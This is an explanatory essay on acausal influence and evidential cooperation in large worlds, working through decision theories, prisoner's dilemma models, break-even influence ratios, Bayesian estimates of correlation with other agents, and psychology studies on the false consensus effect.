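# How to act when unsure how much acausal influence one has over different groups of agents

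## What acausal influence is and what one can be unsure about

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given its beliefs and desires. An act usually matters because of what it causes, but some decision theorists think it can also matter as evidence of what similar agents it cannot affect will choose. Your acausal influence over another agent is how much more likely they are to make a choice, given that you make the matching one, when your choice has no causal effect on theirs.

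Philosophers have argued about acausal influence for more than fifty years, mostly through small and rather artificial thought experiments. The debate became more practical in 2017, with a proposal that people should give weight to the values of agents in parts of the universe they will never reach. Anyone who wants to follow this proposal has to estimate how much influence they have over which agents, and nobody has a reliable way to do that.

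### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

Lukas Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL* uses a game in which Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to give the other $3. They choose at the same time and cannot communicate.

| | Bob pays | Bob keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice pays** | Alice +$2, Bob +$2 | Alice −$1, Bob +$3 |
| **Alice keeps** | Alice +$3, Bob −$1 | Alice $0, Bob $0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which paying is cooperating and keeping the money is defecting. Whatever the other does, Alice and Bob each end up a dollar richer by keeping their money, but both would rather that they both paid than that neither did. Now suppose Bob is an exact copy of Alice, in an identical room with identical instructions.

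Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act that causes the best expected outcome. Alice's payment does not cause Bob to pay. If p is the chance that he pays, she expects 3p − 1 dollars from paying and 3p from keeping her money, so under CDT she keeps it. Bob, her copy, reasons the same way, so both gain nothing.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), Alice should choose the act that would be evidence of the best expected outcome. If she and her copy, Bob, are deterministic, they must choose the same act. Paying is then proof that Bob pays and is worth $2, while keeping is proof that he keeps and is worth $0, so an EDT agent pays.

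Functional decision theory (FDT) also recommends paying, but for a different reason. An FDT agent chooses as if it were setting the output of the decision procedure it shares with others. Here both players run the same procedure in separate rooms, so Alice gets $2 if it outputs "pay" and nothing if it outputs "keep". An EDT agent treats the similarity between the players as evidence of what the other will do, while for an FDT agent the similarity matters because the two choices are logically linked, like the answers of two calculators working on the same sum.

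The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* traces the split between EDT and CDT to how the column states in tables like the one above must be independent of the acts. CDT requires causal independence. EDT requires probabilistic independence, meaning that performing an act must not change how likely the states are. "Bob pays" and "Bob keeps" are causally but not probabilistically independent of Alice's act. So the argument that Alice does better by keeping "whatever Bob does" is sound under CDT, but under EDT it relies on a table with unsuitable states.

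### From a copy to an alien

Exact copies are rare. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Caspar Oesterheld, 2017) gradually relaxes the assumption that the copies are identical. One near-copy has lost a childhood memory, another is better at basketball, and a third reads the instructions in a different font. These differences don't affect the reasoning that leads to the choice, so Alice can still be nearly certain that a near-copy will make the same choice she does.

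The next case is separate people who happen to think alike. Oesterheld adapts a game that the writer Douglas Hofstadter tried on his friends and colleagues and described in 1983. Twenty players receive the same letter and answer C or D. Answering C adds $2 to every other player's payoff, and answering D adds $5 to one's own. Each player gets $38 if all answer C and $5 if all answer D. For an EDT agent, C is the better answer if giving it raises the expected number of other C's by more than two and a half, which is an average influence of about 13 percentage points over each of the other nineteen players. This is far less than near-certainty, but real people may have less influence than that. In Hofstadter's trial, Martin Gardner defected "with a sigh of regret", and another friend tossed a coin. Oesterheld would not treat his own answer as settling the others', though he can imagine circumstances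 in which he would cooperate.

An alien is the hard case because it may have none of the options that a human has, which makes it unclear which of its acts matches Alice's. Finnveden suggests describing acts more abstractly. A human and an alien could both decide to "be more inclined to help the values of agents whose choices plausibly go with mine", even if they then did completely different things. It remains disputed whether one has much influence over agents so different from oneself.

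To talk about all these cases at once one needs a measure. Finnveden, in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, writes d(B|A) for A's estimate of her acausal influence on B:

d(B|A) = A's probability that B does the matching act if A acts − A's probability that B does it if A does not

Suppose now that Bob is a stranger who thinks in a similar way to Alice. She thinks he is 75% likely to pay if she pays and 25% likely to pay if she keeps her dollar, so d(B|A) is 0.5. Her expected gain is 0.75 × $3 − $1 = $1.25 if she pays and 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 if she doesn't, so an EDT agent pays. With these stakes, an EDT agent pays whenever d(B|A) is above one third. Bob's general generosity is irrelevant. If Alice thought he was 90% likely to pay whatever she did, d(B|A) would be zero and she should keep her dollar.

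These probabilities are degrees of belief, so "correlation" in this literature describes what an agent believes rather than a statistical pattern in past behaviour. Oesterheld points out that two similar agents who always made the same choice would show no correlation in a record of their behaviour, because neither ever varied. Alice could still be entirely justified in believing that Bob would do whatever she did.

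It also follows that influence belongs to particular decisions, not to agents. Alice's and Bob's choices might be closely linked when they decide whether to pay, but not at all when they decide what to eat for breakfast. Influence also depends on what Alice knows when she chooses. In one of Oesterheld's variants, a postal worker with an almost perfect record of predicting these games looks at a player's card and tells her that eighteen of the other nineteen players will defect. The players and their habits of thought haven't changed, but her choice now gives her almost no evidence about theirs, so she has almost no influence over them.

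Acausal influence between two agents can be stronger in one direction than the other. Finnveden describes three players in a circle, each of whom usually learns what the neighbour on the right has done before choosing whether to send that neighbour money. Each player has little influence over the neighbour on the right, because that neighbour's choice is mostly known, but much more over the neighbour on the left. This game is an exception in Finnveden's essay, which otherwise sets aside cases where one agent observes or predicts another. Bob might pay because he predicts that Alice will, but the influence discussed here comes only from similarity, as when Bob pays because he thinks the way Alice does.

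### Why distant agents come into it

On Earth, acausal influence rarely changes what someone should do, because there are relatively few people and they usually have better evidence about one another than their own choices provide. A large enough universe would contain far more agents, including many about whom we have no better evidence than our own choices.

The visible part of the universe is about 93 billion light-years across, and there is good reason to think that the universe extends well beyond it. Measurements put the curvature of space very close to zero. In the usual models, space is infinite if its curvature is zero or negative, and finite but much larger than the part we can see if its curvature is slightly positive. The evidence for an infinite universe is weaker than it sounds, because no instrument can distinguish exactly zero from nearly zero and every measurement comes from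 our own neighbourhood. Concluding that the universe is infinite relies on the assumption that the rest is like the part we see.

Oesterheld discusses several other ways there could be a very large number of agents, any one of which would probably be enough. The universe might expand and collapse in endless cycles. Under eternal inflation, a popular theory of the early universe, ours is one of many universes with differing physical constants. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which between 10% and 50% of physicists supported in a few informal polls, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch. He also argues on prudential grounds that someone who gives only even odds to a universe full of agents should still plan mainly for that case, because her choices matter more there. This argument fails for people who care about average welfare, since one civilisation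 affects the average most when there are few others.

Size gives one a reason to act only if one also cares what happens in places one cannot causally affect. The agents one hopes to cooperate with must also care about places they cannot causally affect, because otherwise nothing one does here can benefit them. Many people probably don't care much about such places. Oesterheld notes that most people would save a child from a nearby pond but give little to charities working far away. Others hold that suffering, art or friendship matters wherever it occurs.

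Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) combines the idea of a large universe with the prisoner's dilemma. In ECL, you help the values of distant similar agents because doing so is evidence that they help yours. Oesterheld introduced the idea as multiverse-wide superrationality, where "superrationality" is Hofstadter's word for cooperation between people who know that they reason alike. According to CLR's *Overview*, a list of writings kept by the Center on Long-Term Risk, the centre and its predecessor organisation did some of the research, but ECL is no longer one of the centre's priorities.

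In Oesterheld's example, an agent cares only about reducing involuntary suffering and lives where hardly any is left. She can remove a little more, which is worth 1 unit to her, or help build a happy society full of art and science, which is worth 100 units to agents elsewhere who value such things. Somewhere else, an agent who cares about art is in the reverse position, with plenty of art around her and a lot of suffering she could easily relieve. If the two reason alike, the first agent's decision to help the other is evidence that the second does the same, and each gains more than she gives up.

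The link to any one alien may be very weak. Oesterheld allows that 99.99% of agents may have no correlation with us on this question. If a billion are still correlated with us, and our cooperating makes each of them one percentage point more likely to cooperate, we can expect ten million more cooperators. There is also a loss to count, because some of those agents will share our values and would otherwise have served them directly.

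### Three things to be unsure about

A person considering ECL can be unsure about three separate things: how strongly she is correlated with a group, how many agents the group contains and what they value, and whether a correlation without causation should count in a decision.

Suppose Alice has a dollar, worth $1 to her if she spends it on her own cause. She could instead cooperate by spending it on the cause of some distant art-lovers. Each art-lover has the same choice in reverse, and each one who cooperates does good that Alice values at $0.01. Assume there are 1,000 art-lovers, her influence over each is 0.2, and, for simplicity, nobody else shares her values. Under EDT, cooperating gains her 1,000 × 0.2 × $0.01 = $2 and costs her $1. The other rows change one thing at a time.

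| What Alice believes | Expected help from the art-lovers | Net result of cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 art-lovers, influence 0.2, EDT | $2.00 | +$1.00 |
| Influence only 0.02 | $0.20 | −$0.80 |
| Only 200 art-lovers | $0.40 | −$0.60 |
| CDT, with the first row's figures | $0 from her choice | −$1.00 |

Each change is enough to turn her against cooperating, but what could change her mind back is different in each case.

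If Alice is unsure how strong the correlation is, she is unsure how the art-lovers think, what they know when they choose, and how much similarity it takes for one decision to be evidence of another. She can be unsure of d(B|A), even though it is her own estimate, because it can depend on something she does not know. Finnveden gives a case in which an agent has even odds on a fact that would make her influence total if true and zero if false, so her current estimate is 0.5. Similarly, if Alice gives even odds to 0.2 and 0.02, she can use 0.11, which makes the art-lovers' help worth $1.10 and cooperation barely worthwhile. For distant minds, nobody has a track record to check such estimates against, and the hypotheses to weigh are rival accounts of what makes two decisions alike.

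The number of art-lovers is a factual question for cosmology and biology, though a remote one. If 1,000 and 200 are equally likely, the expected number is 600, and with influence back at 0.2 their help is worth $1.20. What the agents value is also a factual question, but it affects the calculation differently. If all 1,000 shared Alice's cause, they would have spent their dollars on it anyway, and her decision to fund art would be evidence that they were abandoning it too.

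A causal decision theorist can accept every figure in the first row and still refuse, because Alice's dollar causes none of the $2. The standard test of this disagreement is Newcomb's problem. Isaacs and Levinstein's *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* gives the usual version. A highly reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would also take a second box, which holds $1,000. An EDT agent takes only the closed box, since doing so is strong evidence that the million is there. A CDT agent takes both, because its choice can't change what is already in the closed box. Oesterheld cites a survey of philosophers, published by David Bourget and David Chalmers in 2014, in which about 30% favoured taking both boxes and about 20% favoured taking one.

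No observation will settle whether Alice's choice influences her copy's. If she pays in the game against her copy and wins $2, a causal decision theorist will say that the copy would have paid anyway, so she could have had $3. As Oesterheld observes, both sides expected what actually happened and disagree only about what would have happened if she had not paid.

It is also not obvious that Alice can average over her uncertainty between EDT and CDT as she did with her other doubts. If she gives the two theories even odds, her +$1 under EDT and −$1 under CDT cancel exactly, but only if a dollar of expected value counts equally under both, and neither theory provides a way to compare them. With a million art-lovers instead of a thousand, the EDT figure rises to +$1,999 while the CDT figure stays at −$1. The Evidentialist's Wager relies on this kind of difference in stakes to argue that EDT should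 determine the decision even for someone who thinks it is probably false.

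## Setting up the decision: groups, influence and the break-even ratio

Alice's dollar was easy to assess because nobody else shared her values, but a very large universe will contain other agents who share them. Her influence over those agents counts against cooperating, and she has to weigh it against her influence over everyone else.

### A million agents

Chi and Aldred (2024), in *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, model this choice with 1,000,000 agents. You are one of 10,000 who have exactly the same values. The other 990,000 want things that are neither good nor bad from your point of view, such as paperclips. Each agent can either defect, which produces $1 worth of whatever it values, or cooperate, which produces $3 worth of value spread evenly over the values of all million agents. Each agent's share of that $3 is $0.000003, and 10,000 agents share your values, so each cooperator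 produces 3 cents' worth of what you value.

Your choice raises the probability that each agent with your values chooses the same way by 0.002, and the probability that each of the others does by 0.001. The influence ratio is your influence over an agent who shares your values divided by your influence over one who does not, so here it is 2.

| Source of value to you | If you defect | If you cooperate |
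|---|---|---|
| Your own act | $1.00 | 10,000 × $0.000003 = $0.03 |
| 9,999 other agents with your values | 9,999 × 0.002 × $1 = $20.00 | 9,999 × 0.002 × $0.03 = $0.60 |
| 990,000 agents with other values | $0 | 990,000 × 0.001 × $0.03 = $29.70 |
| Total | about $21 | about $30 |

Under EDT you should cooperate, which is about $9 better by your values. Under CDT only the first row counts, so you should take the dollar.

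You can think of your choice as bringing other agents along with it. In expectation, about 20 agents with your values and 990 with other values make the same choice as you. If you defect, 21 agents, including you, each put $1 towards your values. If you cooperate, each agent puts in only 3 cents, but there are 1,011 of them, almost fifty times as many.

The model leaves out the contributions of the many agents who will cooperate or defect whatever you do, because these are the same in both columns. The totals are therefore not forecasts of how much your values will receive. But if 0.002 and 0.001 are values of d(B|A), the difference between the totals is exactly the difference your choice makes to your expected value.

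### The break-even ratio

Chi and Aldred work through only this one set of numbers. The general rule below is not theirs, but it follows from their model once letters replace the numbers:

- m is the multiplier, the total value that an agent produces by cooperating for each dollar it could have produced for its own values.
- f is the fraction of all agents, including you, who share your values.
- n_s and n_o are the numbers of other agents with your values and with other values.
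- p_s and p_o are your influence over an agent of each kind.

Each cooperator contributes m × f to your values, and each defector who shares them contributes 1. You should cooperate when

m f (1 + p_s n_s + p_o n_o) > 1 + p_s n_s

The 1 inside the bracket and the 1 on the right both stand for you. If the population is large enough, you make up a negligible part of both sides and can drop out of the calculation, which leaves

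m f p_o n_o > (1 − m f) p_s n_s

The left side is what your values gain from strangers who switch to cooperating. The right side is what they lose when agents who share them do the same, since each of those agents now contributes m f instead of 1. In a large population n_o/n_s is (1 − f)/f, so you should cooperate when

p_s / p_o < m(1 − f) / (1 − m f)

The right-hand side is the break-even ratio, at which cooperating and defecting are equally good. With m = 3 and f = 0.01, it is 2.97/0.97, or about 3.06. The model's influence ratio of 2 is below that, so cooperating is better. If you had four times as much influence over agents who share your values as over the rest, defecting would be better.

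The break-even ratio depends mostly on the multiplier:

| Multiplier m | f = 0.1% | f = 1% | f = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 1.50 | 1.51 | 1.59 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.02 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 3.01 | 3.06 | 3.86 |
| 5 | 5.02 | 5.21 | 9.00 |
| 10 | 10.09 | 11.00 | no limit |

If few agents share your values, the break-even ratio is almost equal to m. Cooperation that produces three times as much value is then worthwhile if you have less than about three times as much influence over your own side as over strangers. If cooperating produces no extra value, so that m is 1, it is worthwhile only if you have more influence over strangers than over your own side.

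The fraction f matters more when your values are common. Once m × f exceeds 1, cooperating produces more for an agent's own values than defecting, so even a CDT agent should cooperate. With a multiplier of 3, this happens when more than a third of all agents share your values. Chi and Aldred mention this as a limitation, since it is an artefact of spreading the benefits evenly. If everyone shared your values, "cooperating" would simply mean taking $3 for them instead of $1.

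### Does only the ratio matter?

Chi and Aldred say that in a large population, having very little influence over each agent doesn't favour defecting, though many people expect it to. If all your influences were smaller than you thought, cooperating and defecting would lose value in the same proportion, so only the ratio between your influences would matter. They add that your absolute influence does matter in smaller populations. A million agents may not be enough to make it irrelevant, so the required population size is worth checking.

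| Change to the model | p_s | p_o | Defect | Cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.002 | 0.001 | $21.00 | $30.33 |
| Both influences ten times stronger | 0.02 | 0.01 | $200.98 | $303.03 |
| Both halved | 0.001 | 0.0005 | $11.00 | $15.18 |
| Both cut to a tenth | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | $3.00 | $3.06 |
| Both cut to a twentieth | 0.0001 | 0.00005 | $2.00 | $1.54 |
| Only p_o halved | 0.002 | 0.0005 | $21.00 | $15.48 |

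If you halve both influences, cooperating is still much better than defecting, but if you halve only your influence over strangers, it is clearly worse. So Chi and Aldred are right over most of this range. But the dollar you can take directly does not shrink with your influence. Once both influences fall below about 9% of their original level, that dollar outweighs the benefit of cooperating and you should defect, even though the influence ratio is still 2. With a hundred times as many agents in the same proportions, both influences could fall a further hundredfold before defecting became better.

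When the influence ratio is close to break-even, the direct dollar can change the decision even at stronger influences. Suppose the multiplier is 2 and the influences are back at 0.002 and 0.001. Defecting is then better, even though the influence ratio of 2 is below the break-even ratio of 2.02, which alone would favour cooperating. The 1,011 cooperators contribute 2 cents each, or $20.22, while defecting yields $21.00. Both influences would have to be about five times stronger for cooperating to be better.

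Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, reaches a similar result in a more general setting. He sorts agents into types by their values and circumstances. In his model, a player's expected value is its own contribution plus (n − 1) times the average contribution from another player, where n is the number of players and the average depends on how likely each type is. When n is large, the player's own contribution becomes negligible. Players can also doubt whether others reason in the relevant way at all. If a player doubts all types equally, the doubt makes no difference when n is large. If it doubts other types more than its own, the effect is the same as believing that those types are rarer, and it has less to gain from cooperating.

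He notes that this reasoning may fail if there are about as many types as players. Each new player then brings new values, so the expected number of players of any given type stays roughly constant however large the universe is. The situation could resemble a game with only a few players, in which one's own contribution still matters.

The million-agent model has a similar problem with rare values. Suppose only 100 agents share your values and the influences are as before. Each cooperator now contributes 0.03 cents to those values, so cooperating is worth about $0.30 to you and defecting about $1.20. With these numbers, an agent should defect if fewer than about 1,000 agents share its values.

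### What the model leaves out

This matters for everyone else too, because your choice is evidence only about agents whose situation is similar to yours. Chi and Aldred point out that a very small group would always do better by defecting, but they still model its members as more likely to cooperate if you do. Very large groups have the opposite problem. If all 990,000 other agents wanted paperclips, each could produce $2.97 worth of paperclips by cooperating and only $1 worth by defecting, so they would cooperate whatever you did, and your choice would not be evidence about theirs. The model makes most sense if the 990,000 are split into many groups about the size of yours, such as 99 groups of 10,000, so that every agent faces the same decision as you.

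The even spread also means that every agent you help can help you. Chi and Aldred show with a separate example that cooperation does not require this. Agent A can take $1 or give B $4, B can take $1 or give C $5, and C can take $2 or give A $7. A cannot do anything for C. But if all three reason alike and think of their options as taking or giving, A's decision to give is evidence that C gives too, and A can expect $7 instead of $1.

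A more serious simplification is treating the other groups' values as neutral from your point of view. Suppose another 10,000 agents want exactly the opposite of what you want, so every dollar spent on their values cancels a dollar spent on yours. Each cooperator would then put 3 cents towards your values and 3 cents against them, and the $30 from cooperating would disappear. Sensible cooperators would not fund both sides, but they would then need a better rule than spreading their money evenly.

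Values can also overlap in part. Finnveden, in *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, gives each distant civilisation a number between 0 and 1 for how far its values overlap with yours. You can either benefit your own values by x units or benefit a randomly chosen civilisation by 1 unit. If you ignore acausal influence, you should help the random civilisation when x is below the average overlap, f. With ECL, you should help it when

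x < f + (1 − f) × b/a

Here a is your average influence over civilisations, weighted towards those whose values overlap more with yours, and b is the same average weighted towards those whose values overlap less. If every overlap is either 0 or 1, a/b is the influence ratio, 1/x is the multiplier, and the rule becomes the break-even formula above.

The first term in this rule is your direct concern for what other civilisations value, and the second is the extra reason ECL gives you to help them. The less their values overlap with yours, the greater the proportional difference ECL makes. Finnveden tries an average overlap of about 18% and an influence over civilisations with different values that is a third as strong. The limit on x then rises from 0.18 to about 0.45, so ECL makes helping a random civilisation about two and a half times as important. He says he feels "pretty clueless" about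 the influence figure and calls the numbers terrible. He expects that with more thought he would settle on a factor between 1.5 and 10.

All these calculations add up the contributions of separate agents. As Treutlein points out, this does not work for every set of values. Someone who cares about average happiness across the universe cannot assess one civilisation's contribution without knowing about the others. The same is true of someone who thinks a work of art is worth less if many like it already exist elsewhere.

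### Where the gains come from

The multiplier of 3 is also an assumption. Chi and Aldred expect large gains from cooperation, for much the same reasons that trade benefits people on Earth, but they do not estimate their size.

One reason is diminishing returns. If an agent wants to preserve species, almost every species in its own region may already be safe, so further effort there would achieve little. In other regions, nobody may have started, and a small effort by the agents there would achieve a lot. The same applies to an agent who wants to reduce suffering if hardly any is left in its region. It is less clear whether returns would diminish for a technologically advanced civilisation that could produce what it valued in bulk.

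Agents can also gain from comparative advantage, which means giving up less of one good to produce another than someone else would have to. A civilisation with many quarrelsome neighbours has good opportunities to promote peace, while one surrounded by empty space might more easily build something vast. The Foundational Research Institute (FRI) described the idea on its blog as pursuing whichever of the cooperators' priorities you have a comparative advantage in, instead of your own top priority. These gains may be limited because environments help to shape values, so agents may already live where it is easiest to produce what they want.

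Some values are cheaper to satisfy together. Suppose one agent values minds that experience athletic achievement and another values minds that experience friendship. Both would value minds that win at a team sport with their closest friends. If a dollar spent on such minds is worth 75 cents to each agent, it produces $1.50 of value in total, compared with $1 if spent on one agent's values alone, which is a multiplier of 1.5. For rare values, the break-even ratio is then also about 1.5, so an influence ratio of 2 would rule out cooperation. Neither exactly opposed nor identical values can produce gains of this kind.

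Whatever their source, the gains only count if they reach the intended agents. If distant agents misjudge what others want and waste half of what they produce, a multiplier of 3 also becomes 1.5. Chi and Aldred expect agents to be fairly competent at helping one another. Broad guesses about an alien civilisation's values may be enough, such as that agents interested in ECL would usually prefer more resources to fewer, even though nobody can work out those values exactly.

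The multiplier is also not independent of influence. Chi and Aldred suggest that superintelligent AI systems with goals their makers did not intend may have the most power to help us, but that we have almost no influence over them. We might have much more influence over near-copies of ourselves in other quantum branches, but they have less power and would probably have served our values anyway. A multiplier based on the most powerful agents does not belong in the same calculation as an influence estimate based on the most similar ones.

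With diminishing returns, agents can also give strangers a small part of their resources and keep the rest. Treutlein models two types of agent with equal resources, which they divide between their own values and the other type's. In one version, the value produced is the square root of the resources spent. In the other, it is the logarithm, so returns fall off faster, and each agent starts with a billion units. Treutlein varies how much weight each type gives to the other. If the two types are equally common, these weights correspond to influence ratios, and his formulas give the following results for a compromise that treats both types alike.

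| Influence ratio | Given to the other type (square root) | Gain over defecting (square root) | Given to the other type (logarithm) | Gain over defecting (logarithm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 41% | 50% | 93% |
| 3 | 10% | 5% | 25% | 30% |
| 9 | 1.2% | 0.6% | 10% | 9% |

Neither version has a break-even ratio in this range. As the influence ratio rises, each type gives less to the other and gains less in return, but some cooperation is still better than none. How quickly the gains shrink depends on how sharply returns diminish. At an influence ratio of 9, cooperation brings very little benefit in the square-root version, while in the logarithmic version each type still gives the other a tenth of its resources.

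## Estimating how far one's choice is evidence about others' choices

Chi and Aldred invented illustrative influences for their million-agent model, so anyone using the model has to estimate her own. She can do this in two ways. She can estimate how likely another agent is to be applying much the same reasoning to much the same problem. Or she can treat her own choice as one observation of how agents like her choose, and work out how much it should change what she expects the others to do.

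### Shared reasoning

Suppose Alice thinks there is a 10% chance that Bob runs the same decision procedure on the same inputs as she does, and that otherwise his choice has nothing to do with hers. Her influence over him is then 0.1, because there is a 10% chance that he will do whatever she does.

The hard part is deciding how much two agents can differ and still count as running the same procedure. Some people think influence drops sharply between exact copies and agents who use the same decision theory in slightly different situations, or even in different moods. Others think following the same formal decision theory is enough for significant influence. Nobody has a test that would settle this for distant agents.

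Sometimes a very weak link between two agents' choices is enough to favor cooperating. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action*, a philosophy paper that applies EDT to voting, describes a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets $1,000 for informing on the other and $1,000,000 if the other stays silent. Suppose the chance that both make the same choice is the same whichever option a player takes. Under EDT, she should then stay silent if that chance is above 50.05%. At that threshold her influence is only 0.001, meaning that the other player is 0.1 percentage points more likely to stay silent if she stays silent than if she informs.

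### One's own choice as an observation

People who would make a particular choice usually give higher estimates of how common it is than people who wouldn't. Psychologists call this the false consensus effect and long regarded it as a mistake, but Dawes (1999), in *A message from psychologists to economists*, defends the inference behind it. Suppose two people each draw a chip from a bag of red and blue chips in unknown proportions. The one who draws blue should expect a higher proportion of blue chips than the one who draws red should. If one draw gave no evidence about the bag, a second wouldn't either, and nobody could learn anything from 100,000 draws. Dawes sees no reason why a person's own choice should be weaker evidence about others' choices than a stranger's is.

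How much Alice's choice should count as evidence about others' choices depends on what she believes beforehand. Let s be the share of agents in a large group who cooperate. Statisticians often describe uncertainty about a share with a Beta(a, b) distribution, in which a and b work like the numbers of cooperators and defectors already seen. The probability density at s is proportional to s^(a−1) × (1 − s)^(b−1), and the expected share is a/(a + b). Beta(1, 1) is the uniform distribution, in which every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

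Now suppose Alice regards her own choice as a random draw from the group, so that if the share is s, the probability that she cooperates is s. By Bayes' rule, her cooperating multiplies the density by s, which turns Beta(a, b) into Beta(a + 1, b). Her defecting multiplies it by 1 − s, which gives Beta(a, b + 1). The expected share is therefore

- (a + 1)/(a + b + 1) if she cooperates
- a/(a + b + 1) if she defects

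The share of the group that Alice expects to cooperate is 1/(a + b + 1) higher if she cooperates than if she doesn't. If Bob belongs to the same group, the expected share is also her probability that he cooperates, so this difference is d(B|A). With a uniform prior, she expects two thirds of the group to cooperate if she does and one third if she doesn't, so her influence is one third.

If Alice has already seen n other agents choose, and k of them cooperated, she adds k to a and n − k to b. Her influence becomes 1/(a + b + n + 1), or 1/(n + 3) if she started with a uniform prior, regardless of k. The more choices she has seen, the better she knows the share of agents who cooperate, so the less she can learn from one more choice. Finnveden notes in *Implications of ECL* that people who use EDT can influence only what they haven't yet learned about, so learning more can reduce their influence.

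The table shows how much a player with a uniform prior in Oesterheld's twenty-player game can expect to gain from the others by answering C, depending on how many of their answers she has seen.

| Answers already seen | Influence over each remaining player | Remaining players | Expected gain from answering C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 19 | $12.67 |
| 3 | 17% | 16 | $5.33 |
| 4 | 14% | 15 | $4.29 |
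| 10 | 8% | 9 | $1.38 |
| 18 | 5% | 1 | $0.10 |

Answering D is worth $5, so under EDT she should answer C if she has seen three answers or fewer, and D if she has seen four or more.

In a large universe, even the small influence left after many observations can matter. After 1,000 observations, Alice's influence over each remaining agent is about 0.001, the figure Chi and Aldred assume for strangers.

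For any prior, not just a Beta distribution, d(B|A) is the variance of the share divided by m(1 − m), where m is the expected share. So Alice's influence depends on how unsure she is about the share. If she knew that exactly 30% of the group cooperated, and nothing else linked Bob's choice to hers, she would have no influence over him. But if she also thought there was a 10% chance that Bob was running her own decision procedure, she would keep an influence of about 0.1 however many other people she had watched.

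*Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* discusses a related objection, that a voter with access to polls and past results learns almost nothing from her own vote. It replies that such information can also reveal correlations. A voter might discover that she has backed the winner in every past election, or that other voters are weighing the same considerations as she is. The first discovery comes from comparing her record with other people's, and the Beta calculation leaves out such comparisons. So learning what others will do shrinks her influence, but learning that they are like her can increase it.

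### Who belongs to the group

The derivation assumes that Alice's and Bob's choices are drawn from the same pool. This is plausible if they are students at the same university, but much less so if Bob is an alien.

Suppose she gives even odds to two hypotheses: that humans and aliens cooperate at the same unknown rate, or that the aliens' rate is independent of ours. Her influence over an alien is then half her influence over another human. With a uniform prior, her influence over an alien is 17% before she has seen anyone choose, and about 0.05% after she has seen 1,000 humans choose. Watching humans reduces both influences by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays at 2. The odds between the hypotheses also stay even, because nothing humans do is evidence about whether aliens resemble them.

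Dawes describes a study by Stephen Hoch in which some people treated their own answers as evidence about the wrong group. Consumers predicted how consumers in general would answer a survey, and they would have done better to give their own answers more weight. Business students made the same predictions, but their own answers were negatively related to the consumers'.

A negative relation like this cannot be typical within a group. As *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* points out, if one person in ten always does the opposite of the other nine, each of the nine makes the same choice as eight people and the opposite choice from one. If all ten had the same influence over one another, that influence could not be lower than −1/9. In a very large group, this lower limit is practically zero, so an agent who thinks she is typical has little reason to expect the others to do the opposite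 of what she does.

### What people infer from their own choices

Dawes's argument concerns what people should infer from their own choices, and the best-known data on what they do infer come from a 1977 study. Lee Ross and colleagues asked Stanford students to walk around campus wearing a large sign that read "Repent!" Those who agreed estimated that about 62% of students would agree, while those who refused estimated that 29% would. A student who started with a uniform prior and updated only on their own choice would produce the same gap of 33 percentage points.

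In *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, Krueger and Clement (1994) tested whether people reason like this. They described the Stanford study to 222 students and asked what percentage had agreed to wear the sign. They then told the students to imagine meeting one participant who had agreed, then three, then twenty. The students also reported whether they would have agreed themselves.

| Participants said to have agreed | Gap implied by a uniform prior | Actual gap between students who would agree and those who would refuse |
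|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33 points | 20 points |
| 20 | 4 points | 15 points |

The gap hardly narrowed, though it should have almost disappeared. The researchers gave 97 other students the same problem with coloured chips and told them that every mixture of red and blue was equally likely. After one blue chip, the correct estimate is 67% blue, but the median answer was still 50%. Most people ignored a single chip, even though they gave too much weight to their own choice, which is also a single observation.

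In another experiment, Krueger and Clement asked 122 students whether they agreed with 40 statements from a personality questionnaire and to estimate how many people in general would agree. They explained the bias to some students, showed others the true percentage after every estimate, and did both for a third group. None of this significantly reduced the students' tendency to overestimate agreement with their own answers.

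These experiments compare different people, whereas d(B|A) compares two expectations held by the same person. Students willing to wear the sign may have known different people than students who were unwilling. Still, the results are a reason to distrust a strong feeling that "others like me will do what I do", especially if one already has plenty of evidence about the others.

One's own answer can still be useful evidence about others' answers. Dawes reports a study in which students in Oregon predicted how most students at Berkeley had answered items on a personality test. Their predictions were quite accurate when they expected the majority to agree with them, but not at all accurate when they expected the majority to disagree.

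Experiments with cooperation are closer to the subject but harder to interpret. In Hofstadter's 1983 trial, fourteen of the twenty players defected and six cooperated, so two players picked at random would have given the same answer about 56% of the time. The players all received the same letter and many were Hofstadter's friends, but it evidently takes more than this to make people's choices match reliably. One trial cannot show how much the share of cooperators would vary between similar groups, and a player's influence depends on how uncertain she is about that share before anyone answers.

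In *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky report that many people defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma if they know the other player's choice, whether it was to defect or to cooperate, but cooperate if they don't know it. This violates the sure-thing principle, which says that someone who would make the same choice whatever the answer to a question should also make it without knowing the answer.

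An EDT agent could behave this way. Before she knows the other player's choice, her cooperating may be evidence that the other player cooperates. Once she knows it, she has no influence over it and should defect. Shafir and Tversky instead explain the pattern by saying that people facing uncertainty often fail to think through what they would do in each case. We can't tell from the pattern alone which explanation is right.

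The participants in these experiments were predicting or playing against people with similar brains and often a similar education, so none of the experiments measures influence over distant agents. At most, the results show that one's own choice can be good evidence about what similar people will choose, and that people are bad at judging how strong that evidence is.

### Total and usable influence

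Even a correct estimate of how often others do as Alice does may overstate the influence she can exploit. Suppose she usually gives to charity out of kindness, and many agents across the universe are kind in the same way. Her giving is then evidence that they give. But if she starts to give because of this evidence, she is no longer choosing the way they do, since those who have never thought about acausal influence will still give or not give for their old reasons.

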